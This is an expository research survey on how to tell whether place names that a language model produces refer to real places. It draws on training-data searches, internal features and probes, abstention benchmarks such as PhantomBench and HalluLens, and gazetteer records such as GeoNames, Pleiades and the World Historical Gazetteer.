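An exact match in the training text may not be what caused a model to produce a passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies that the deletion had missed, some overlapped with other text in shorter pieces, and some followed a pattern that was easy to continue, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the passages could still be completed.

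A model can output a string that doesn't appear in its training text. Even when the string does appear there, the model might have produced it without having seen it. Both should be more likely with a place name such as "Weldborough Road" than with 25 tokens of prose.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure influence more directly with TrackStar, a method that estimates how much each training passage moved a model towards a particular answer. To check the estimates, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much more probable the answer became. TrackStar was the best of the methods they compared at finding influential passages, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential passages only strengthened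 the model's general expectations about names or the type of fact. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact when models and their training texts were larger.

By analogy, passages about other hot springs may have contributed more to the name "Weldborough Hot Springs" than anything written about Weldborough. Which passages a name came from matters for whether the name refers, but much less to a traveller, who wants to know whether the place exists. A surveyor's report that puts Pellam Spring on a map is evidence that the spring exists, even if the model didn't learn the name from it.

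### How well counts separate real names from invented ones

The most direct evidence comes from names of people, companies and products. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, had a language model make up names that resembled real ones. They then searched for the real and invented names in the Pile, a public collection of text that was the only training data for the models they studied. They used 500 real and 500 invented names for each of several types of fact. Depending on the type of fact, the median number of occurrences was 112 to 1,989 for real names and zero to two for invented ones.

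That is a large difference, but the real names were easy to find because they came from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia is part of the Pile. Where the invented names had a median of two hits, about half of them occurred at least twice, presumably because real people or things had the same names. Invented names of people turned up most often. A tester who checked only whether a name had any hits would have accepted many invented names as real.

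Sui and colleagues provide evidence that a search of the training text might find little or nothing about some real people. They searched an archive of Black writing, much of it never widely distributed, for people who appeared in at least three of its documents but hardly at all in OLMo-2's training text. They found 322 names with fewer than 100 matches each, and kept 156 after removing people whom the documents mentioned only in passing. Some real hamlets are presumably just as rare in the training text.

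#### Counts as a sign of wrong answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, asked whether counts in the training text can help to detect wrong answers. They built a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, and tested versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which ask for general knowledge, and CoQA, which supplies a passage that contains the answer.

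Zhang and colleagues counted how often each run of one to five tokens in a question occurred in the training text. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out, in several capitalisations and spacings. For each answer, they counted single tokens, pairs of tokens and the whole answer. In their main analysis, they treated an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

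The counts were weak signs on their own. For the two general-knowledge sets, counts from the question had an AUC of only about 0.6. For CoQA, they were no use, but the frequency of the whole answer was a good sign because very common answers were often wrong. The best single sign was the answer's average log-probability, which measures the probability the model assigned to the words it produced.

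Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to combine these signs. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each classifier labelled correctly for the larger model, averaged over five runs. "Raw counts" are average frequencies, and "sequence scores" measure how often each token followed the ones before it.

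| Questions | Classifier | Log-probability of the answer only | With raw counts | With sequence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Single threshold | 76.2 | – | – |
| TriviaQA | Decision tree, depth 3 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA | Decision tree, depth 7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| NQ-Open | Single threshold | 64.2 | – | – |
| NQ-Open | Decision tree, depth 3 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 55.2 |
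| NQ-Open | Decision tree, depth 7 | 55.2 | 73.3 | 61.2 |
| NQ-Open | Neural network | 54.6 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| CoQA | Single threshold | 69.7 | – | – |
| CoQA | Decision tree, depth 3 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| CoQA | Decision tree, depth 7 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| CoQA | Neural network | 70.7 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

The classifiers in the last two columns also used the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gains. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the gains were at most two percentage points. On NQ-Open, the best result rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points. A second analysis, which accepted answers that shared enough words with a reference, is stronger evidence for this gain. In that analysis, the decision trees of depth 3 to 10 scored 49–52% without raw counts and 61–65% with them, and the results varied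 less.

Some of the errors that the added signs detected were formatting errors. In one decision tree for NQ-Open, the sequence scores separated a group of 57 wrong outputs from the rest. In the examples Zhang and colleagues give from this group, the model had only repeated the label that introduces a question.

Zhang and colleagues scored wrong answers, not names without referents, so their results don't show that searching for names works badly. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's largest city, the answer is wrong, but counting uses of "Canberra" could not reveal the error because the name refers to a real city and is very common in the training text. The experiment did not measure how well counts detect names that nobody has used.

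They also found that many ordinary strings, such as "Asked king to send him", never occur in the training text, despite its size. Of the five-token runs in NQ-Open's questions, 44% had no hits, as did 21% of the four-token runs. "Weldborough Hot Springs" may well be five tokens long too. But the absence of a name is more informative than the absence of an ordinary phrase of the same length, because people make up phrases as they need them but tend to repeat a place's name whenever they mention it.

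#### Names that never occur together

In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used counts from the training text to decide when a model should look something up. Their program first retrieves documents if the names in a question are rare in that text. It then checks each sentence the model writes. If the sentence relates two things whose names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the program retrieves more documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

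One question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. After a first retrieval, the model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". These two names never occur together in the training text, so the program searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Across two sets of questions and three sizes of OLMo-2, the program's share of exactly correct answers was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method.

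Min and colleagues also examined 385 false sentences from answers that were wrong despite these checks. The second check had flagged about half of them. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. Requiring the whole statement to appear in the training text raised the share flagged to about 80%, but increased retrievals by 39–51%.

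The same weakness would affect a test of place names that looked only for the parts of a name. A list of things to see in Tasmania might mention both Weldborough and the hot springs at Hastings, so the parts of "Weldborough hot springs" would occur together even though no such springs exist. The tester has to search for the whole name. False alarms also do more harm here than in Min and colleagues' program, where they only cause an unnecessary search. A false warning about a hamlet could make a traveller believe that a real place doesn't exist.

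### What a missing name is worth

How much we should conclude from a search without hits depends mainly on how often real places are unattested. Suppose that a model outputs 1,000 place names, of which 100 are invented, and that 95 of the invented names have no hits for the supposed place. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. If u is the share of real places without hits, Bayes' rule gives

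> P(invented | no hits) = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × u).

For well-documented places such as towns, u might be 1%. Nine of the 900 real names would then have no hits, so 95 of the 104 names without hits, or 91%, would be invented. For hamlets, u might be 30%. Then 270 real names would have no hits, and 95 of the 365 names without hits, or 26%, would be invented, so almost three quarters of the warnings would be about real hamlets. Once u exceeds about 10.6%, a name without hits is more likely to be real than invented.

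None of these experiments measured u for hamlets or springs, but it may be high. Min and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions by how often the names in them occurred in OLMo-2's training text, and for 180 questions the average was zero. The questions were about real people and films, so some of these zeros may come from unusual spellings rather than missing records. If 18% of real places had no hits, the probability would be 0.37. Official lists also have gaps. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) estimates that about 2% of the locality descriptions in a New Zealand sample contain names missing from the national gazetteer.

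The assumption that 10% of names are invented also matters, and models probably invent a larger share of their hamlets than of their towns. If 40% of the hamlets in the output were invented and u were still 30%, the probability would be 0.68. That might justify a warning, but the search would have raised the probability only from 0.40 to 0.68, compared with 0.10 to 0.91 for the towns, so it is least informative about obscure places.

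Under the same assumptions, fewer than 1% of the names with hits are invented, whether u is 1% or 30%. This assumes the tester has removed hits that refer to other places with the same name. If half of the invented names had hits because real places shared them, about 5% of the names with hits would be invented when u is 1%.

### Closed collections, new names and other scripts

Few developers publish their training text, so for most models the tester has to search a substitute. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's training text to check answers from GPT-5-chat, and the share of exactly correct answers was 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative on two sets of questions. This suggests that large collections have much in common, at least on subjects like film directors, but an obscure creek may appear in one collection and not in another.

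The uncertainty also affects researchers who need names that aren't in a model's training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to generate city names from the letter patterns of real ones and remove any that turn up in the GeoNames database or on the web. The remaining names could still appear in a training text that nobody outside the company can read.

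A training collection from 2024 cannot contain the name of a suburb founded in 2026, so a search of that collection correctly shows that the model did not inherit the name from its training text. But a model with a search tool may have found the name on a web page, so the tester should also search the pages that the model retrieved.

Names from other scripts are harder to search for. The name of a village in Georgia may appear hundreds of times in Georgian letters but never in Latin ones. If a model transliterates the name for an English reader, the name has a valid chain of use, but a search for the English spelling finds nothing. The tester can add the Georgian spelling to the list of variants, but may have to guess it, because different Georgian letters can be transliterated as the same Latin letter.

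## Whether the model registers that a name is new to it

A tester who can't search a model's training text may still find signs that a name appeared in it, because a name that occurred often enough should have affected the model's parameters. The tester can look for this effect in the model's internal activity, or ask about the name and see whether the model answers. On the causal-historical theory, a sign that the name was in the training text is also a sign that people had used it, which is what a search would have shown.

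### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A single number usually contributes to many patterns, so the lists are hard to interpret directly. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each list as the sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. A feature is active on a token if the sum for that token includes it, and many features are active only on one recognisable kind of text.

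Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took 7,904 cities from the public database Wikidata, along with basketball players, films and songs, and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about each one. For each city, they asked about its country, population, elevation and coordinates. A city counted as known if the model got at least two of these right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped cities for which the model got exactly one right.

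They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score as a sign of unknown names is

> share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active.

For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around the ninth. Some features scored well on all four kinds of name, so they were not just responding to something specific to cities. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

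The second feature separates places the model can describe from places it can't, not real places from invented ones, because every city the researchers used to find it exists. One of their examples of an unknown name is "the city of Anthon", which is a real small town in Iowa. They also tried the features on 283 songs released after the cutoff date of the models' training text. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often, even though the songs are real.

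The features affect whether a model answers a question. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each kind while adding the pattern for unknown names to its internal activity, a technique called steering. The model declined almost every question. When they instead prevented the model from producing this pattern, it declined far fewer questions than usual. Steering with the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

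Part of the explanation is that later layers retrieve facts about a name by drawing on its last token, and the feature for unknown names makes them draw on it less. The retrieved facts can be false. A follow-up post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes an Arabic example in which the model put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering still worked. This single example suggests that a model can register a name as familiar even when it retrieves false facts about it, much as people can acquire Peano's name while being wrong about what he achieved.

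### A default that familiar names switch off

The same post mentions related work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known names suppress the model's default refusal. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. A group of features associated with being unable to answer was active, apparently because these features are active on any user's question unless something inhibits them. They were strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names inhibited both groups, and the model answered "Basketball".

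The researchers then activated the features for known names while asking about Batkin, and the model picked a sport more or less at random, in one case chess. In the reverse experiment, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the mechanism they found is probably only part of what happens.

If this account is right, the model treats every name as new unless something marks it as familiar, rather than detecting that a name is new. A name can be marked as familiar even when the model has no answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without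 any intervention when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

"Weldborough Hot Springs" could mislead a model in a similar way. Weldborough is a real town and "hot springs" is a common phrase, so the parts of the name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though the full name is new.

The mechanism also cannot act until the name appears. If a user asks for seven hot springs in Tasmania, the question does not mention Weldborough Hot Springs, so it contains no unfamiliar name that could make the model decline. The name first appears when the model invents the place, so a detector for travel articles has to examine names as the model writes them or afterwards.

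### Checking names as the model writes them

Obeso and colleagues trained probes that examine each token as the model writes it. A linear probe multiplies every number in the token's list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

> p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list, w the weights and b a constant. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. A name's score is the highest probability that the probe gives to any of its tokens, which helps when only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. The probe adds almost no computation to running the model, unlike ten repeated sessions.

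The training examples came from long answers that models wrote to questions about scientific topics, famous people and court cases, and to requests for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to label the names, dates and citations in these answers. On Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also trained small changes to the model reached 0.90.

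The labels used to compute these scores are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another check, Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling procedure caught 729 of the 904 errors (81%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. If one item in ten were false and these rates held, the procedure would flag about eight false items and 14 true ones in every hundred. The AUC measures how well the probes agree with these imperfect labels.

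The probes may also be detecting a general sign of guessing, not just new names. Their training examples included wrong dates as well as invented names, and the probes also picked out wrong answers to mathematical problems without being trained to. A sign of guessing would be useful to a traveller, but it wouldn't always separate invented names from real ones, because a model can guess a real name or repeat an invented one that it has learned.

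A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect errors in text that another had written. A tester could therefore run an open model over an article written by a closed one and apply a probe to the open model's activity. The result would depend partly on which names occurred in the open model's training text.

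### Questions that assume the thing exists

A simpler test is to ask a model about a name and see whether it abstains, by declining to answer or saying it doesn't know the thing. Jung and Gonen did this on a large scale with PhantomBench, which contains 62,411 made-up expressions. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names, mostly of events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

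They made the names by joining a common pattern from real names to a less common word or phrase. For example, "Battle for" and "Wagner" gave "Battle for Wagner". For terms, they also blended words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". They then searched for each name in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens and removed any that occurred even once. Of 109,573 candidates, 31,001 (28%) were already in the collection, most of them three or more times. A model that recombines parts of names in the same way will presumably often produce names that people have already used.

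The questions differed in what they took for granted. "Is 'Delta Air train crash' a real event?" leaves open whether there was a crash, but "What was the location of the event 'Delta Air train crash'?" presupposes one, because no location could be correct without a crash. Gemma 3 12B nonetheless answered the second question, replying that the crash happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and that people also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

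Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full collection and the others on smaller selections. The table shows how often, in percent, several models failed to abstain on a selection of 1,200 names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
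| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

For most of these models, the question asked made a large difference to how often they accepted a made-up name. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the 23, did so 9% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 28% of the time when asked where it was. A model may therefore treat a name as real in a travel article and still say that the place doesn't exist when asked directly. A tester should ask whether the place exists in a new session, since asking how to get there would encourage the model to keep treating the place as real.

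Larger and newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of "where" questions answered fell from 33% to 16% as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model answered 43%. GPT-OSS 20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had one of the largest gaps between the existence question and the others. It did better with medium reasoning than with low, but with medium reasoning it often ran out of space before answering, and the rates exclude those cases.

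Few of the names resemble "Weldborough Hot Springs". The closest group has 441 names that Jung and Gonen built from the names of creative works and places, and they did not separate the two. On this group, the six models they tested on the full collection failed to abstain an average of 18% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 35% of the time when asked where it was. The gap seems to extend to names of this kind, but the rates for towns or springs could be quite different.

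#### How good the labels are

A name can be missing from the collection's 2.6 trillion tokens and still belong to something real, so Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of the names and terms again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search, classified 104 of them (4.6%) as existing. They also used it to generate other wordings for each one, and for 156 (6.9%) at least one of these was in the collection. Some of the other wordings meant something else, so the true figure is probably lower than 6.9%. Leaving out either group changed the results by about a third of a percentage point on average.

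Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled which answers, including its own, were abstentions. Four people labelled 120 answers, and the model passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any one of them.

An answer that counts as an abstention may still contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found that 23 made specific claims about something related. In 11 of those 23, the related information was false or concerned another thing that doesn't exist. For example, a model might correctly say that a hot spring doesn't exist, then send the user to another one that doesn't exist either.

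### Caution and recognition

A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on made-up names without recognising anything. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common real things. Most models abstained much less on these, but the models that scored best on made-up names, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more than others on real things.

In an earlier benchmark, *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 models from 2024 would accept made-up names as real. For one set of names, they recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which gave 8,000 names such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked these against lists of real names. For a second set, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called "Storyhouse", and used a search engine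 to check that these didn't exist. Averaged over the two sets, the share of names accepted as real ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B.

Bang and colleagues also asked the models 5,000 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The share of made-up names that a model declined, minus the share of these questions that it declined, gives a rough measure of how selective it was.

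| Model | Made-up names declined (%) | Wikipedia questions declined (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 | 20 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 4 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B was second best of 13 models at declining questions about made-up names, but it declined questions about real names almost as often. GPT-4o accepted many more made-up names, but its refusals were much better evidence that a name was made up. The comparison is rough because the questions about real names, which came from Wikipedia, asked for details such as who played the flute on a certain song. A model may recognise the song but decline because it doesn't know who played the flute.

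All 13 models accepted more of the recombined names than of the names that language models had invented, possibly because familiar parts make a whole name seem familiar, as may happen with "Weldborough Hot Springs". But the two sets also cover different subjects, and models may be worse at judging whether a beetle exists than whether a bookstore does.

Bang and colleagues noticed that models often denied the existence of things they had made up themselves, and used three models to produce the names partly for that reason. Those models had been asked to invent something. If models also deny the existence of names they invent by accident, asking a model about each name in its own article would catch some of them.

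#### Rare names look like new ones

Common names are the easy case. Obscure names look harder, because Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.78 between abstention on made-up names and abstention on rare real ones. They counted a name as rare if it occurred no more than 15 times in the collection they searched, and the names of many hamlets may well meet that definition.

The wording of the abstentions was also similar for made-up and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted them into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar name and asking for context. They measured the distance between two groups of names as half the sum of the absolute differences in each kind's share, so 0 means identical mixtures and 1 means no overlap. The median distance across eight models was 0.09 between made-up and rare names and 0.43 between made-up and common names.

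Much of the difference from common names came from evasive answers that still implied the thing was real, such as that it had no particular date. A tester should therefore check how an abstention is worded before counting it as a warning. For example, "Tarrowby has no recorded founding date" implies that Tarrowby is a real place, unlike "I have no record of Tarrowby." But the wording is unlikely to help with the harder task of telling a rare name from a new one.

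### Unseen cities and fictional ones

To find out whether a model responds to a name's familiarity or to its having a referent, researchers can compare familiar and new names that have no referent. Some fictional cities are familiar from stories and films, while a city name that a researcher has just generated should be new to the model. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 21 open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

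Their fictional statements include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in a well-known cartoon. Their synthetic statements include "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", in which both names are new. They generated one set of synthetic names to match the letter pairs of real names and another to match those of fictional names, which makes odd spelling alone less likely to explain any difference.

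They first asked each model whether true statements about real cities were correct, such as that Surat is in India. They then asked again with 100 statements placed before the question, either fictional ones, about places such as Bikini Bottom, or synthetic ones, about made-up places such as Norminsk. After the synthetic statements, the median model stopped accepting 51% or 53% of the true statements it had accepted before, depending on the set. After the fictional statements, the figure was 27%, or 17% when they used only statements that are true in the story.

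A separate measurement by Dies and colleagues fits this. They ranked the types of statement by the probability that the models gave to the last part, such as a city's location. Averaged over cities and two other subjects, true and false statements about real things ranked highest, followed by fictional statements and then synthetic ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last part of a synthetic statement can also be made up, and a model will naturally give an invented word like "Jamoates" a lower probability than "the Pacific Ocean".

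The same difference complicates the main result. A hundred statements full of new words are stranger to read than a hundred statements about cartoons and novels, so the models may have been reacting to the strangeness of the whole text. The researchers also could not check which names had been in the training text, so they inferred this from the names' sources. The large effects appeared only in the models' answers. When the researchers retrained a probe for truth in the models' internal activity to count the fictional or synthetic statements as true, its classification changed for fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities.

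Still, the experiment supports a distinction that the causal-historical theory would lead us to expect, between a name being familiar and its referring to something real. People have used "Bikini Bottom" many times, which can make the name familiar to a model, but those uses lead back to a cartoon rather than to a real city.

### What an unfamiliar name is worth as evidence

Recognition can give both false positives and false negatives as a test of reference. "Bikini Bottom" is familiar but has no referent, while the name of a real hamlet may be unfamiliar because few people have written about it. How much this matters depends on the places in question.

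Suppose again that 10% of the place names in a model's output are invented, and that the model abstains on 91% of these when someone asks whether the place exists, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did with made-up names in PhantomBench. Suppose also that it abstains on 2% of real towns and 60% of real hamlets (these two rates are guesses). If the model abstains on a town, the probability that the name is invented is

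> (0.10 × 0.91) ÷ (0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.83.

For a hamlet, the same calculation gives 0.14, hardly more than the initial 0.10. But if the model confirms that the hamlet exists, the probability that the name is invented falls from 0.10 to about 0.02. So with this model, recognition would be fairly good evidence that an obscure name refers to something, but a failure to recognise the name would be almost no evidence that it doesn't.

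A more credulous model would be useless for this. When asked whether made-up names existed, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 47.5% of them. If it confirmed 40% of real hamlets, it would confirm invented names more often than real ones, so its confirmation would slightly raise the probability that a hamlet was invented. Before relying on a model's answers, a tester should therefore ask it about made-up names and about real places as obscure as the ones in question, because almost any model would look reliable if tested on famous cities.

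## Looking the name up in gazetteers and on the web

A reader who doubts that a hot spring exists will probably look for it on a map before questioning the model about it. A program can look it up in a gazetteer. GeoNames, one of the largest, holds about 25 million place names, according to *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*. A lookup can use both theories of reference. An entry's position and type show whether a real place fits the model's description, and its sources, if it lists any, are evidence of a chain of use.

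### Matching a name to an entry

1. Find each place name in the output, along with the type and region that the text gives for it.
2. Collect candidates from the gazetteer. These are entries with a similar name, and entries of the same type near the stated location.
3. Compare each candidate's spelling, type and position with the output.
4. Accept the name if exactly one candidate agrees on all three. Reject it if none does and the gazetteer normally lists such places in that region. Otherwise defer the decision and look for other evidence.

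The route planner in *LLMAP* (2025) searches by location. It sends Google's map service a point, a radius of 5,000 metres and a type of place, and receives the names and coordinates of matching places, 20 at a time. A tester could request every spring near Weldborough in the same way. An empty result would be better evidence than a failed search for "Weldborough Hot Springs", because it wouldn't depend on what people call the spring or how they spell it.

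To compare spellings, a program can use a formula such as this:

> similarity = 2 × characters shared in the same order ÷ total characters in both names

"Tarrowby" shares seven letters with "Harrowby", a real place in Lincolnshire, so 14 of the two names' 16 letters match, or 88%. "Orangeotild" also shares seven with "Grangeville", but these names are longer, so only 14 of 22 letters match, or 64%. With a threshold of 80%, a program would accept Tarrowby, which is invented, and miss Orangeotild, which is probably a garbled copy of Grangeville. Checking the location helps with both mistakes. Harrowby is far from Nevada, where the model put Tarrowby, while Grangeville is in the part of Idaho that the weather map seems to show. A program can therefore tolerate more misspelling when a candidate is in the right place.

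*Pleiades alignment* shows why a tester needs the option to defer. It records an attempt to link archaeological sites to Pleiades, a gazetteer of ancient places. The compiler's rule was to accept an entry only if its title or description matched and its position was within about 5 kilometres of the site. A search for Ugarit, a major Bronze Age city in Syria, found no distinct entry, so the compiler left the link blank until someone could check by hand. A program that could only accept or reject names would have classed Ugarit as invented.

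Position also matters when the name is real. In *Comprehending Spatio-temporal Data via Cinematic Storytelling using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model the coordinates of a taxi trip and asked for a story that named places along the route. The places existed, so a lookup that compared only names would have passed them all, even though most had little to do with the route.

### What an entry records

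The simplest gazetteer entries have a name, a pair of coordinates and a type. Historical gazetteers also record the source of each piece of information. The table shows part of a sample record for Samarkand from *Place Record Anatomy*, a guide to the World Historical Gazetteer, a database that links places from many historical sources.

| Field | Samarkand | Use in a check |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Samarqand, Marakanda and others, with language and script | Finding other spellings to search for |
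| Position | 39.65° N, 66.96° E, within 1 km | Comparing with the stated region |
| Type | City, trading hub | Telling a town from a spring |
| Source | Arrian's history of Alexander, for "Marakanda" | Tracing who used the name |
| Dates | 330–150 BC, for "Marakanda" | Checking that the use came before the model |
| Certainty | 0.85, for "Marakanda" | Weighing the evidence |

The Pleiades gazetteer records places, names and locations separately. Gillies, Becker and colleagues explain in *Conceptual Overview* that a place can be included because an ancient text mentions it, even if nobody can now locate it. They also treat the same spelling as two names when it belongs to two places. Sainsbury similarly holds that Marco Polo started a second name spelled "Madagascar". This rule also makes sense for a detector, because finding an entry for "Aberdeen" doesn't show that the gazetteer contains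 the model's fishing hamlet.

### A written chain of use

Historical gazetteers use "attestation" broadly, for any claim about a place that rests on a source. The World Historical Gazetteer gives an illustrative history of one such claim, which begins with the travels of Ibn Battuta, from about 1355. An English translation followed in 1929 and a dataset of medieval Islamic travel routes in 2018. A scholar then contributed the claim to the gazetteer, where an editor approved it in 2023.

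This record is the closest existing thing to a written version of Kripke's chain. It starts with a traveller, Ibn Battuta, who may well have visited the place he named. It shows how a written use of the name reached a database, but the chain of use is still incomplete because the record doesn't show how he learned the name from the people there or who first gave it to the place. The record is usually enough for a tester, because the difficult question is whether anybody used the name for the place at all.

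Gadd (2026), in *PLATO*, sets out a more exact format for these records, though the format was still in an early version in November 2026. Contributors can mark one source as derived from another, such as a printed edition made from a manuscript. A program could follow these links back and count only the sources at the start of each chain, so the tester would not have to separate copies from independent attestations by hand.

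The format also preserves differences that a count of search hits would lose. A medieval record of a man called "Willelmus de Bonestou" is weaker evidence of a place called Bonestou than a record that mentions the place directly. Some sources mention a thing only to deny that it existed. In an official return of 1886 on market rights in England and Wales, 1,000 of the 1,813 rows are denials. Gadd requires any program that can't represent a denial to leave it out, because the program would otherwise record it as a claim that there was a market. A search for "Weldborough Hot Springs" has the same problem, because news reports that the springs don't exist also contain the name.

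These gazetteers define certainty differently. Pleiades' *Association Certainty* has three levels, which depend on how far commentators agree that a name or location belonged to a place. In Gadd's format, a score from 0 to 1 gives the contributor's confidence, and a separate field records how firmly the source makes the claim. A score of 0.85 is therefore the contributor's judgement, not a finding that 85% of such claims are true. Low certainty also need not mean that the place's existence is doubtful. Pleiades marks locations for Mons Graupius, where a Roman army fought the Caledonians, as "uncertain" because scholars can't agree where it was.

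Few places have records this good. Of the 244,759 references in Pleiades, Gadd counts only 21,652 (9%) that contributors cite as evidence, while 143,418 are suggestions for further reading. Pleiades is also small, with just over 42,000 places, about 34,000 of which came from a single atlas of the Greek and Roman world (Elliott 2026, *Catching up with the daughters of Atlas*). A tester who doubts that a canyon in Peru exists will usually have only a name and a point on a modern map to go on.

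### Whether a model could replace the lookup

If models had learned enough geography, a tester could ask a model whether a place exists instead of checking a gazetteer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on questions about real and invented places. In one question, the model chooses whether "Silver Spoon Cafe", "Haidian Library" or neither is a point of interest in Beijing. A model that picks the café has accepted an invented place, while one that picks "neither" has overlooked the library, which is real.

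On these existence questions for Beijing, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 48% right, while random answers got 41%. Across the benchmark, models overlooked real things more often than they accepted fabricated ones. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven of the models in five other cities. The table gives the averages of the seven scores in percent, next to the score for random answers. Relation questions ask, for example, which places are near each other.

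| City | Existence | Random | Relations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Beijing | 41 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| London | 42 | 43 | 37 | 37 |
| Cairo | 45 | 44 | 35 | 40 |
| Kabul | 47 | 42 | 34 | 39 |
| Sucre | 48 | 39 | 35 | 38 |

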